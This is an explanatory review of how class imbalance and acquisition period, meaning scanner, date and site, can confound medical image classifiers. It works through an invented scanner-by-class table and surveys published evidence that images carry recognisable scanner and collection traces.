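# Confounding by acquisition time and class imbalance in medical imaging datasets

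## Class imbalance, acquisition time and confounding: the basic ideas

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image of part of the body, such as a chest X-ray or a brain scan, and returns a score for a diagnosis. Developers build classifiers from past images with known diagnoses. In many collections, the images of a rare disease come from different years or machines than the images of the common condition. A classifier can then separate the two groups by recognising the year or the machine, which doesn't help in a clinic where sick and healthy patients pass through the same scanner in the same week. Researchers call this kind of misleading link confounding.

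An acquisition period is the span of time in which a hospital made an image, together with the equipment and procedures it used then. Date and equipment usually change together, but researchers have studied equipment far more than date. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026), which benchmarks remedies for shortcut learning, lists acquisition protocols, scanner artefacts, demographic imbalances and hospital workflows as sources of the problem, but does not mention date. Results about scanners or hospitals are therefore only indirect evidence about dates.

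### How developers train and test a classifier

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers, with one or more for each pixel. Convolutional neural networks are a common design for processing these grids. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, explains in its *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* that small filters slide over the image and pick out edges and textures, and further layers combine these into larger patterns. The last layer gives a score, usually between 0 and 1.

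Training adjusts the numbers inside the network until its scores fit the known diagnoses. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, set out the standard procedure. A loss function L measures how far the score f(x) for an image x lies from the true label y, which is 1 for the disease and 0 otherwise. Training looks for the function f with the smallest average loss over the n training images:

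R(f) = (1/n) × Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

This average, the empirical risk, estimates the expected loss on future patients. The estimate is good only if those patients come from the same population as the training images. Nothing in the formula refers to anatomy, so a model can lower its loss as much by using a faint noise pattern from one detector as by using a tumour, provided the pattern occurs with the label as often as the tumour does.

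Developers usually divide their images into three parts. They fit the model on a training set, use a validation set to check that it is not just memorising examples, and hold back a test set until the end. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) warns that reusing a test set over many rounds of development leaks information from it into the model, making the reported scores unrealistic. Where images are scarce, developers can use k-fold cross-validation instead. They divide the data into k equal groups, test on each group in turn after training on the others, and average the results.

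Researchers normally split a dataset into training and test images at random. As Dockès and colleagues point out, a random split draws both sets from the same distribution. Testing this way exposes memorisation very well, but it can't expose a misleading correlation that runs through the whole dataset, because the test images show the same correlation.

### Class imbalance and an invented dataset

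Class imbalance means that one diagnosis has far fewer images than another. Zhou, Gao and Huang (2026), in *Strategies for Class-Imbalanced Learning in Multi-Sensor Medical Imaging*, define it as the small class having fewer than 30% as many images as the large one, or a ratio above 3:1. They also require that mistakes on the small class put patients at risk. Ratios between 1:10 and 1:100 count as severe. Real collections can easily be this imbalanced. In ChestXray14, a large public set of chest radiographs, some diseases account for under 1% of the images, according to *Integrating augmentation-aware manifold smoothing and momentum-adjusted loss for handling class imbalance*.

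Class imbalance can harm a model even when class is unrelated to scanner or acquisition year. The model may favour the common class and miss the rare one, or it may memorise the few images of the rare class and fail on new ones. Because confounding is a separate problem, it helps to work through a case that has both.

Suppose a hospital assembles 10,000 images, 500 of a rare class and 9,500 of a common class. Some were taken on an old scanner and the rest on its replacement. Most of the rare-class images are old, perhaps because staff had to search far back in the archive to find enough cases.

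| | Old scanner | New scanner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare class | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Common class | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

The table has four cells, one for each combination of class and scanner. If the cells containing 100 and 950 were both zero, each class would come from only one scanner. This would be complete confounding, and no analysis of these images alone could distinguish an effect of the disease from an effect of the scanner. In this table, the link between class and scanner is strong but incomplete.

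A rule could ignore anatomy and flag every image from the old scanner as the rare disease. Its sensitivity, the share of rare-class images it flags, is 400 out of 500, or 80%. Its specificity, the share of common-class images it leaves unflagged, is 8,550 out of 9,500, or 90%.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 89.5%. A program that answered "common" every time would reach 95%, so accuracy is a poor guide when one class is rare. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025) give a clinical example in *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations for radiologists. A tool for finding blood clots in the lung may have 94% sensitivity and 95% specificity, but if only 3% of patients have a clot, 63% of its alarms are false. The scanner rule does somewhat worse, with false alarms making up 950 (70%) of the 1,350 images it flags.

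The most common summary figure is the AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a model scores a random positive image above a random negative one, and 0.5 is chance. For the scanner rule it takes three steps:

- The rule ranks a pair correctly when the rare-class image is old and the common-class image is new, with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.
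- The pair ties when both images come from the same scanner, with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26.
- Ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85.

Someone who saw only the 0.85 would think the rule was a fairly good diagnostic model. The class imbalance doesn't inflate this figure, because sensitivity and specificity are each calculated within one class. A dataset with 500 images of each class, and the same scanner proportions within each class, would also give 0.85.

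Two more numbers describe the strength of the link. The phi coefficient is a correlation between two yes/no variables, from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no link. It compares the products of the two diagonals of the table and divides by the square root of the product of the four totals:

φ = (400 × 8,550 − 100 × 950) / √(500 × 9,500 × 1,350 × 8,650) ≈ 0.45

Unlike the AUC, phi depends on the class sizes. If the classes were equal in size and the scanner proportions within each class were unchanged, phi would be about 0.70. An imbalanced dataset can therefore have a moderate phi even when it contains a highly predictive shortcut, and anyone who screens by correlation alone might accept this dataset.

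The positive likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by one minus specificity, or 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. Images from the old scanner are therefore eight times as common in the rare class as in the common class. *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* gives a rough scale on which a ratio of 5 to 10 marks a moderate increase in the likelihood of disease. In this dataset, the odds that an image belongs to the rare class are 1 to 19. If the image came from the old scanner, the odds rise to 8 to 19, a probability of about 30%.

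Relying on the scanner also lowers the training loss. A standard choice is logarithmic loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A model that gives every image a 5% chance of the rare class has an average loss of 0.199. A model that uses only the scanner, and predicts 29.6% for old images and 1.2% for new ones, has an average loss of 0.137, nearly a third lower, even though it uses no information about the disease itself. This reduction measures the scanner's utility, the field's term for how much knowing an attribute, such as the scanner or the year, helps predict the label.

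Imbalance alone would not make the scanner predictive of the class. If 50 of the 500 rare-class images came from the old scanner, one tenth as in the common class, the ratio would still be 1:19 but the rule's AUC would drop to 0.5. Imbalance does make the link between scanner and disease harder to unlearn. Only 100 images, one percent of the collection, show the rare disease on the new scanner, so missing all of them adds little to a model's average loss.

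### What confounding is, and what it is not

Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda (2017), in *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds*, define a confound in image-based prediction as a variable that affects the image and whose association with the target differs between the sample and the population where developers intend to use the model. The old scanner is a confound if it changes how images look and if, in the clinic, patients with the rare disease are no more likely than others to be scanned in it.

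Under this definition, the same variable can be a confound for one clinic and not for another. If a hospital still sends suspected cases to the old machine in the proportions shown in the table, the sample represents its practice and the scanner is not a confound. Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022), in *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, would still object to a model that relied on the scanner. They worry about paying for a brain scan to get information that could be recorded directly for less. A diagnosis that only restates which scanner was used adds no information, even if it is often right.

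Dockès and colleagues reject the term "confounding" for predictive models. In epidemiology, a confounder is a variable that influences both a treatment and an outcome, which distorts the estimated effect of the treatment. A predictive model does not estimate such an effect, and they quote a causal inference textbook's statement that, for pure prediction, "the concept of confounding does not even apply". They also object on practical grounds, because removing the effect of age from the inputs worsened their predictions of smoking status among UK Biobank participants in every configuration they tried.

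That is a good argument against adjusting for every variable, but a weaker one against adjusting for the scanner. Age also helps predict smoking in the target population, so removing it discards useful information, whereas a change of scanner doesn't alter anyone's risk of disease. Dockès and colleagues would call the invented dataset an example of dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to build a model and the data it is used on. The definition from Rao and colleagues includes that mismatch, so the disagreement is mostly about vocabulary.

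Selection bias arises from how images enter a dataset. Castro and colleagues show that when inclusion depends on both the image and the diagnosis, selection can create an association that the wider population lacks. For example, a curator who accepts old images mainly when they show the rare disease creates a link between image age and diagnosis, which confounds the dataset. But a dataset can be confounded without selection bias. If the disease really was more common while the old scanner was in use, a complete and accurate archive would contain the same link.

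A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but not in the setting where the model will be used. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reserves the term for features that a model relies on, and uses "spurious correlation" for a link that exists only in the data. A table of counts can establish the link, but showing that a model relies on it requires an experiment on the trained model.

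A well-trained model can still learn a shortcut. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) distinguishes algorithmic bias, which comes from imperfect models, from dataset bias, which would appear even in a model that made no errors on its biased training data. Better optimisation fixes only algorithmic bias.

The FDA's glossary describes drift as a change over time in the data that a deployed model receives, which can degrade its performance. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) treats changing patients and practices as a separate problem from the accidental fitting of confounders. A model that depends on the scanner is flawed from its first day of use, though drift may expose the flaw, for instance when the hospital replaces a machine.

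Comparing overall proportions between development and use can miss this fault. Castro and colleagues call a difference in scanners or protocols acquisition shift, and a difference in the share of diseased patients prevalence shift. Neither need occur here. A clinic could have 13.5% old-scanner images and 5% rare diagnoses, just like the invented dataset, but no link between scanner age and diagnosis.

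### The argument in five premises

The case that the acquisition period can spoil a classifier has five premises:

1. In the dataset, diagnosis and acquisition period go together. This is the class-period association.
2. The period leaves traces in the image from which a model could recover it.
3. The trained model uses those traces when it scores the disease.
4. Ordinary tests share the association and so miss the fault.
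5. In use, the association weakens or disappears.

If all five conditions hold, the reported performance overstates how well the model will work for patients. Each condition needs its own evidence, because evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence of another. For example, dates and scanner names in the image files can establish whether class and acquisition period are associated, but not whether the period can be inferred from the pixels (detectability).

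A model won't necessarily use the acquisition period just because it is visible in the images, and this is the least certain step in how confounding arises. If the disease were unmistakable in every image, a model could bring its loss close to zero without using signs of the scanner. Kelly and colleagues write that algorithms will use whatever signals are available to do well on the dataset. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* makes the weaker, probably safer claim that models could in principle rely on the relevant features alone but frequently do not. The risk grows when the shortcut is easier to learn than the disease or when the signs of disease are noisier, as with a subtle, rare disease that has few examples.

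*Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* includes a small review of 20 papers from the journal *Radiology*, found by searching for machine learning in 2022 and 2023. Fourteen of them trained or evaluated a model. Thirteen of those divided their data without regard to time, and the other did not specify its method. Rieckmann, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning models aimed at identifying risk factors for reducing morbidity*, make a similar criticism of health research more widely, using simulations and population data from Guinea-Bissau rather than images. The two papers show how often researchers ignore time, but not that any of the imaging models in question had learned to recognise when an image was acquired.

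In a controlled experiment, Rao and colleagues predicted people's age from brain scans, with acquisition site as the confound. Age and site were linked in the training data but not in the test data. Across this experiment and a second one with gender as the confound, predictions were more accurate when the training data had no such link. The target was a continuous quantity rather than a rare diagnosis, and the experiment did not vary the acquisition date.

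## Why rare diagnoses often come from different years and equipment

The first of the five premises is that diagnosis is associated with acquisition period in the dataset. This association is usually a by-product of how people found the images. Rare diseases don't have to come from different years or machines than common ones, and the strength of the association varies a lot between collections.

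Published counts give a rough measure of that strength. When an attribute has only two values, such as old and new scanner, a rule based on that attribute alone has an AUC equal to the average of its sensitivity and specificity. This gives the same 0.85 as before for the invented dataset, and the calculation works for any study that lists its patients and controls by scanner, hospital or type of examination.

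### Searching the archive for rare cases

Suppose a hospital sees 25 patients a year with a rare disease and many thousands without it. Collecting 500 rare cases takes 20 years of records, while the latest year alone has enough common cases. If the curators take the common cases from that year, 95% of the rare-class images will be older than every common-class image. A rule that labels every image from before the latest year as rare would then have an AUC of 0.975.

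Finding enough rare cases can require searching more years of records. *Availability and quality of paraffin blocks identified in pathology archives* (Patel, Gupta and colleagues, 2007) tested whether four US centres in the Shared Pathology Informatics Network (SPIN) could still find stored tumour tissue. Each centre looked for 100 common and 100 rare tumours. The researchers added five years to the search window to give every centre a better chance of finding enough rare tumours. They also dropped choriocarcinoma and retinoblastoma from the rare list because some centres had too few cases.

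The rare tumours dated from 1988 to 2005, and 62% were more than five years old. The common tumours dated from 1990 to 2005, and 64% were at least ten years old, so the common cases were, if anything, older. The rare cases were not older because, under the study plan, a pathologist was to pick cases at random from each year in both categories. Collecting rare cases over many years therefore need not link diagnosis to time, provided the common cases come from the same years.

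The way each centre finds its cases can undo such a plan. Harvard found its common tumours mainly with a new search tool, which returned the most recent cases because they were easy to fetch from on-site storage. One centre accepted cases from outside hospitals only if the tumours were rare. Patel and colleagues recorded the dates of tissue blocks and did not study images or scanners, but anyone who photographed those blocks for a classifier would have the same differences in their dataset.

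### Choosing cases and controls separately

In a case-control study, researchers select people with a disease (the cases) and people without it (the controls), instead of taking patients as they arrive. This creates an association between diagnosis and acquisition period when the selection also depends on the period, for example because the controls come from an older project or another clinic. If the researchers draw at random within each diagnosis from one archive, each class keeps the mix of years it already had, so the selection itself doesn't create an association.

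*Accuracy of Deep Learning in Detecting Cerebral Microbleeds* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews models that detect tiny traces of past bleeding on brain scans. All 42 eligible studies used a case-control design. The reviewers rated patient selection as at high risk of bias, partly because cases and controls may differ in equipment, scanning parameters or preprocessing.

The review gives no count of how many of the 42 studies had such a difference. Many of these models also classify small patches of a scan, so patches with and without a microbleed can come from the same patient on the same machine. The concern applies more to models that classify whole patients, and only five studies supplied patient-level results for the pooled analysis. The review is good evidence that one field relies on a design prone to confounding, but weaker evidence that its datasets are confounded.

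*Evaluating Federated Vision-Language and Vision-Only Models for Privacy-Aware Breast Cancer Imaging* (2026) recovered acquisition dates from the file names of a breast thermography dataset, which contains images of heat from the skin. The normal cases came from 2012 to 2014 and the sick ones from 2013 to 2020. In the test set, the year alone distinguished sick from normal cases with an AUC of 0.974.

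Restricting the comparison to the two shared years barely helps. The reported counts imply 13 normal and 2 sick images in 2013, and 1 normal and 5 sick in 2014. Year still gives an AUC of 0.821 on these images, though there are only 21 of them. The confounding is nearly complete, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the disease from that of the period.

### Sending patients to different machines

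Even when all the images come from the same years, patients aren't assigned to machines at random. A frail patient who has fallen is likely to go through the emergency department, while someone with a sore hip may be imaged on different equipment at an outpatient appointment.

For *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues collected 23,602 hip X-rays taken in New York between 2008 and 2016, of which only 779 (3%) showed a fracture. They examined 19 other variables, including age, recent falls, scanner model, department and study date. Fifteen had a statistically significant association with fracture, and the other four had a significant association on at least one scanner.

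They also found a sign that triage was responsible, with staff sending different kinds of patients to different scanners. When they matched the comparison group to the fracture patients by age, sex and symptoms, the odds of fracture became equal on the two most used scanners.

Mammography has a similar split between screening exams, which are for women without symptoms, and diagnostic exams, which usually follow up a suspicion. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues, 2023) reported cancer in 102 of 11,593 US screening exams (0.9%) and 327 of 3,218 diagnostic exams (10.2%) in its test data. Classifying every diagnostic exam as cancer and every screening exam as cancer-free would give an AUC of about 0.78. This example compares types of exam, not dates or scanners.

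An expected link between diagnosis and equipment may not appear in the data. Cushnan, Bennett and colleagues (2021), in *An overview of the National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database*, expected portable X-ray machines to be more common among infected patients, because staff could disinfect them easily and wheel them into COVID-19 wards. Few image files recorded whether a machine was portable, so they extrapolated from the machine models that sometimes did. They estimated that portable machines took 14.3% of X-rays for patients who tested positive and 16.7% for patients who tested negative. This crude method probably missed some portable machines, but it gave no sign of the expected imbalance.

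### Merging collections

Developers who can't find enough images in one place often combine several collections. If the disease is more common in one of them, it will be correlated with the source in the merged dataset, even if none of the collections had a problem on its own.

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared four public chest X-ray collections in *When More is Less*. Pneumonia appeared in 6.8% of the images in one and 1.3% in another. The gap was wider for edema (fluid in the lungs), which appeared in 26.0% of about 192,000 images in CheXpert and 1.2% of about 100,000 in PadChest. If those two were merged, nearly 98% of the images with edema would come from CheXpert, compared with 59% of the images without it. A classifier that predicted edema only from an image's source would then have an AUC of about 0.69. Compton and colleagues note that a hospital could create the same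 kind of link between source and diagnosis in its own data by adding images from a department with different scanners.

Deliberately adding extra positive cases makes the gap larger. Tsue and colleagues combined their US screening exams with a UK collection in which 31.4% of the test exams showed cancer, because its curators had included extra cancers. Based on the exam counts, a rule that flagged every UK exam as cancer and no US exam would reach an AUC of about 0.88. The US images dated from 2008 to 2017 and the UK images from 2011 to 2015, so the two sets differ mainly in source rather than period. Early COVID-19 collections added a difference in date by pairing patients from 2020 with controls from earlier years. Borrowing controls to balance the classes can also add a difference in date.

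Like a merged dataset, a single national database can draw many of its positive and negative cases from different sites. The UK COVID-19 imaging database had 7,500 patients in its training data in October 2020. One hospital site in the Midlands supplied 1,511 of the 3,168 positive patients (48%), and one in the East of England supplied 1,862 of the 4,332 negative patients (43%). Cushnan and colleagues attribute such regional imbalances mainly to how much time local imaging staff had. Positive cases required a long clinical form, so negative cases were easier to submit.

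The ratio of positive to negative cases also varied by manufacturer, even though the database had almost equal numbers of positive and negative X-ray studies overall (5,552 and 5,534). Every manufacturer had both, but some, including Siemens, had many more of one than the other.

The collection rules could also introduce confounding by acquisition time. The organisers asked for earlier images of positive patients, going back to January 2017, but only for images of negative patients from the weeks around the swab test. Leaving out images from before admission cut the positive X-ray studies from 11,725 to 5,552. A developer who kept them all and labelled each image by its patient's test result would add thousands of older images to the positive class, with no counterpart in the negative class. Many of those labels would also be wrong, because the patients had not yet caught the disease.

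### Replacing a scanner during a study

*MAGNIMS consensus recommendations on the use of brain and spinal cord atrophy*, a set of expert guidelines on measuring the loss of brain tissue, calls scanner upgrades unavoidable, particularly in studies that follow patients over time. An upgrade links class to scanner only if the ratio of patients to controls differs before and after it.

Three brain-imaging studies reported enough detail to check:

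| Condition | Patients, before / after | Controls, before / after | AUC from scanner version alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 69 / 63 | 50 / 82 | 0.57 |
| Friedreich ataxia, first visit | 23 / 5 | 15 / 5 | 0.54 |
| Mild traumatic brain injury, at 72 hours | 113 / 52 | 52 / 26 | 0.51 |

In the depression study, *Insular and Hippocampal Gray Matter Volume Reductions in Patients*, patients made up 58% of the people scanned before a 2008 upgrade and 43% afterwards. The brain injury study, *Diffusion Tensor and Kurtosis Imaging Findings the First Year*, had about two patients per control throughout. But its later controls were considerably older than its earlier ones, so the steady ratio across scanners did not make the two periods equivalent.

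*Brain MRI detects early-stage alterations and disease progression in Friedreich ataxia* shows how follow-up visits can strengthen a weak link between diagnosis and scanner. Friedreich ataxia is a rare inherited disease. The controls had only one scan each, three quarters of them on the old scanner, while all the patients' two-year and three-year scans were on the new one. Knowing only which scanner was used, a classifier could distinguish those later patient scans from the control scans with an AUC of 0.875. The researchers were studying change within patients and had no reason to make that comparison, but a developer who reused their images might.

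In all these studies, the links were modest at the first scan, and researchers can prevent them by planning ahead. *White Matter Microstructural Differences between Hallucinating and Non-Hallucinating Schizophrenia Spectrum Patients* used controls from the same scanner version as the corresponding patients.

The rare class is sometimes more common on the newer machine. In the US mammography training set from Tsue and colleagues, 1.1% of screening exams on the newer scanner showed cancer, roughly twice the 0.5% on the older one. The gap was wider in the much smaller test set, at 1.2% and 0.3%, but the lower figure rests on just 14 cancers. The UK data also had a roughly twofold gap.

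### Real changes in the disease, its definition or its treatment

A table of diagnosis by year can look confounded for reasons that have nothing to do with careless collection. The disease itself may have become more or less common. *An assessment of the potential miscalibration of cardiovascular disease risk predictions* deals with such a trend in England, using health records, not images. Changes in the patients' recorded risk factors did not explain the trend, so the researchers added the date on which each patient entered the study to their model:

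h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β_T T₀ + β_X X₀)

Here h(t) is the rate at which patients develop the disease at time t, h₀(t) is a baseline rate, X₀ stands for the patient's risk factors and T₀ is the entry date. The coefficient β_T measures how risk changes with calendar time among patients with the same risk factors.

Even a real link between diagnosis and date does little to distinguish two patients who arrive at a clinic on the same afternoon. If one is scanned on an old machine and the other on a new one, a classifier that infers the date from the scanner could give them different scores for no medical reason.

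When the definition of a diagnosis changes, the labels change even though the disease does not. In 2021 the World Health Organization revised its classification of brain tumours. *Quantification of Ki-67 labeling index in pediatric brain tumor immunohistochemistry images* used data labelled under the older scheme and excluded patients whose diagnoses were no longer in use. If newer cases had been added without this exclusion, the discontinued categories would have contained only old images, and any new categories only recent ones. Collecting more images under the new classification would not fix this problem, which requires reviewing the old cases and assigning current labels, or leaving them out.

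Treatment can change how a disease looks. Cushnan and colleagues warned that a model built on the first wave of COVID-19 might not work well for later patients, citing the steroid dexamethasone, vaccination and new variants among the possible reasons. A model could fail on those patients even if it had learned only real signs of disease. The remedy is to train it on newer patients, whereas a model that had learned to recognize the scanner would need training data with a different mix of patients and scanners.

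Researchers can also attribute too much to time. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* analysed a Polish intensive-care registry that kept the same variable definitions from 2010 to 2020. The association with death changed over time for 22 of 48 patient characteristics. That number fell to 12 after the researchers adjusted for which hospitals were contributing, and to 6 after they also adjusted for the recorded mix of patients. The study did not use images, but it suggests that much of the apparent effect of the year may come from changes in which hospitals and patients are in the dataset.

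Old data are not necessarily confounded. *A convolutional neural network for fully automated total metabolic tumor volume delineation* presents a model that outlines lymphomas, and its main dataset was all acquired before 2014. The paper raises a reasonable concern about acquisition shift, since newer scanners produce sharper and less noisy images, but this is not a sign of confounding.

### Calendar time and the epidemic season

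Rieckmann and colleagues describe several ways calendar time can confound health data. Risk factors and diseases change over the years and with the seasons, and changes in surveillance and diagnostics leave artefacts in the records. In imaging, time can affect the labels because disease prevalence changes, and the pixels because equipment changes. Equipment and disease then become correlated although neither affects the other. Comparing patients within a short period removes most of that correlation, because prevalence and equipment are then nearly constant.

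An epidemic season is the hardest case, because the date does carry diagnostic information. Suppose an infection accounts for 25% of chest X-ray patients in winter and 5% in summer. An X-ray shows a pattern that is three times as common in infected patients as in others. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before the X-ray by three:

- In winter, the odds go from 1:3 to 1:1, a probability of 50%.
- In summer, they go from 1:19 to 3:19, a probability of about 14%.

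A doctor should therefore interpret the same image differently in January and July. Ignoring the season would make the prediction worse, so a blanket rule against using time would be a mistake.

If the hospital installed a new scanner just before the winter in which it scanned most of its infected patients, a classifier could learn to treat the new scanner as a sign of infection. Its scores would appear to track the season, but it would still raise the score of every patient imaged on that scanner even in the following July.

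A model can properly use the date if the link between date and diagnosis will still hold where and when doctors use the model. Several years of data can show whether a winter peak is regular, but a model that associates 2020 with COVID-19 has learned nothing reliable about 2027. Entering the date as a separate, recorded input is also much safer than letting the model guess it from the pixels. Hospital staff can then update the expected rate of infection as the epidemic grows or fades, without retraining the part of the model that reads the image.

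The other condition is that nobody counts the date twice. If the model's 50% estimate already accounts for winter, a doctor who assumes it doesn't may adjust for the season again. Multiplying the odds by the seasonal factor of 19/3, or about 6.3, would raise the probability from 50% to 86%.

Badgeley and colleagues simulated this mistake for hip fractures. A model that directly combined the image with patient and hospital variables had an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.90 for one that treated the image score as independent evidence. The loss was small, but AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so it can miss overconfidence like that in the winter example. In their view, a fully autonomous system can benefit from such variables whether or not anyone knows it is using them. Problems arise when a radiologist has to combine a model's score with other information.

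That seems right about double counting but too generous about autonomy. An autonomous system that relies on the scanner will also fail when the hospital replaces it, and there may be no radiologist to notice.

### How common the problem is

No published survey appears to have tabulated diagnosis against acquisition year across a broad sample of medical imaging datasets. The available counts measure related things, such as 42 of 42 microbleed studies with a case-control design, or 15 of 19 variables associated with fracture in one hospital system. The thermography dataset is a severe and directly dated example, but one dataset can't give a rate. The claim that rare diagnoses often come from different periods rests mostly on how people collect images of them, and on a few documented cases that range from almost no link between diagnosis and period to almost complete confounding.

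Many public datasets do not include enough information to count how many images of each diagnosis came from each scanner or hospital. *A Dual-Branch Frequency-Aware Attention Framework for Rare Neurological Disease Classification* used 2,000 brain images covering five rare diseases, with exactly 400 images of each. The public release does not record the scanner manufacturer, the institution or even the number of patients. All 400 images of one disease could have come from one hospital's scanner, and nobody could tell from the equal class sizes.

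## What the acquisition period leaves in an image

Deleting the date and scanner name from an image file does not remove their effects on the pixels. A classifier can exploit the acquisition period only if those effects are strong enough to recognise, which is the second of the five premises. Networks can recognise scanners and hospitals almost perfectly in several kinds of image. In the few direct tests of whether they can recognise the date, the results were weaker and varied much more.

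### How traces get into the pixels

Image detectors change with age. In digital cameras, individual pixels fail permanently, and the defects accumulate at a roughly steady rate. Jöchl and Uhl (2025), in *Temporal Image Forensics*, review attempts to date photographs from these defects. One study they cite found 0.035 new defects per megapixel per month, or about four a year on a ten-megapixel sensor. This evidence comes from ordinary cameras, but *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* suggests that sensor wear, software updates and maintenance could plausibly also change a medical device's signature over time.

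Software can change an image more abruptly. A CT scanner measures X-rays from many angles, and a program uses them to reconstruct slices of the body. One setting, the reconstruction kernel, trades sharpness against noise. Soliman (2026), in *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI*, used four simple measurements of noise and sharpness to identify how a program had reconstructed a scan, with an AUC of about 0.95 on patient scans and up to 0.995 on a phantom, a manufactured test object.

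The phantom scans used both an older reconstruction method and a newer one, but the files listed the same kernel name, "STANDARD", for both. A hospital could therefore update its software and begin a new acquisition period without that field changing.

The kernel can also affect a model's output. Soliman ran a lung-nodule detector on pairs of images from the National Lung Screening Trial. Each pair came from the same raw scan, with one image made using a soft kernel and the other a sharp one. The detector's diameter measurements differed by an average of 0.27 mm between the two kernels, and eight of 155 nodules crossed a size threshold that doctors use to plan follow-up. The change in the detector's internal features was similar across four manufacturers, so a classifier that learned to associate sharp images with a disease might make the same mistake on another company's scanner.

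In pathology, much of the variation arises before the scan. Laboratory staff preserve, slice and stain the tissue and mount it on glass, and a new batch of dye or a new protocol can alter the tissue's colour. The dyes and tissue then degrade in storage. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) note in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* that a slide scanner's optics affect sharpness, its light source affects contrast, and its compression software affects the stored image.

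X-rays may also have text or markers burned into the image itself. Removing a name or date from the file's text fields does not remove them.

### What survives resizing and cropping

Developers usually shrink images before training. Averaging an X-ray down from 3,000 to 224 pixels across merges about 180 original pixels into each new one, so a single faulty pixel almost disappears. Averaging does little to weaken a change in contrast or stain colour, because the change affects the whole image.

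| Trace | Effect of shrinking the image | Effect of cropping to the organ |
|---|---|---|
| Single faulty pixels | Mostly averages them away | Keeps those inside the crop |
| Fine noise and sharpness | Weakens them | Keeps them |
| Contrast and brightness pattern | Largely keeps it | Keeps it within the organ |
| Stain colour and fading | Largely keeps them | Keeps them |
| Burned-in text | Blurs letters but may leave a bright patch | Removes text outside the organ |
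| Posture and framing | Keeps them | Removes some of the difference |

Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, tested many of these steps on chest X-rays. They trained networks to identify which public collection an image came from, using 100,000 frontal images from each of four collections. Before training, they converted the images to the same file format, compression setting and size. They also cropped to the lungs, covered the top corners with black patches to hide markers, and gave every image the same average and spread of brightness.

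Their best network still averaged 99.28% on the F1 score, which combines the share of correct answers among a network's positive calls with the share of true cases it finds. Guessing among four equally large collections would give about 25%. Further changes showed how robust the traces were:

- Shrinking the images to 64 × 64 pixels gave 97.35%, and 32 × 32 gave 93.67%.
- Cutting the images into patches and shuffling them gave 97.81%.
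- Shuffling every pixel gave 62.52%, although this destroys all shapes and textures.
- Replacing the images with line drawings of the organs' outlines gave 88.62%.

Dack and Dai attribute the result mainly to brightness and texture rather than anatomy. The shuffling experiments support a role for brightness and texture, but the 88.62% result from outlines alone is hard to reconcile with a minor role for anatomy. The lungs filled more of the frame in PadChest, the Spanish collection, than in the three US collections, which could reflect the patients, their posture or the framing.

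The experiment therefore measured the combined effect of everything that differs between collections, including hospitals, patients and diseases. It did not test the effect of date or isolate that of equipment, but it is good evidence that standard preprocessing does not make images from different sources interchangeable.

### Telling machines apart

An older experiment compared manufacturers more directly. In *Name that manufacturer*, Biondetti, Gauriau and colleagues (2020) collected 782 head CT examinations from two Boston hospitals, half from General Electric (GE) scanners and half from Siemens. They kept the patients' ages and sexes similar for both manufacturers and reduced each slice to 256 × 256 pixels.

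Each network had only three convolutional blocks and received three randomly chosen slices from each examination. Two groups of these networks averaged 98.1% and 98.9% accuracy on 162 test examinations, and neither group classified a Siemens scan as GE. The paper does not report balancing the hospitals across manufacturers, so differences between hospitals may have contributed to the accuracy.

Biondetti and colleagues then inserted artificial spheres, imitating tumours or bleeds, into half of each manufacturer's scans and trained networks to detect them at three levels of difficulty. When networks trained only on GE scans were tested on Siemens scans, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 83.3% on the easy task and from 88.1% to 67.9% on the hard one. Most of the extra errors were false alarms.

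Switching from Siemens to GE was less damaging. Networks trained on Siemens scans scored about 96% on both manufacturers in the easy task, and did better on GE than on Siemens in the medium one. Spheres were equally common in both manufacturers' scans, so the manufacturer could not help networks predict whether a scan contained a sphere. The experiment shows that scanner traces can interfere with detection even without confounding.

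Wasserthal, Cyriac and colleagues (2026), in *Extending TotalSegmentator*, trained a model on 57,291 CT examinations from one hospital, University Hospital Basel, to estimate missing information about patients and scans. From scans reduced to a resolution of 2 mm, the model identified the scanner's manufacturer with a score equivalent to 98.8% accuracy on 501 test examinations. It also estimated the X-ray tube's voltage, with an average error of 5.6 kilovolts, as well as image noise and kernel sharpness. The examinations dated from 2011 to 2025, but the model was not trained to estimate acquisition year.

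Scanner traces also persist in the features of foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many images and reused for other tasks. Carloni and colleagues scanned 323 lung cancer specimens on six slide scanners, and again on one of the six at a lower magnification. They ran their test images through five pathology foundation models and plotted the resulting features in two dimensions. For four of the models, the images grouped by scanner, even though every scanner had imaged the same specimens.

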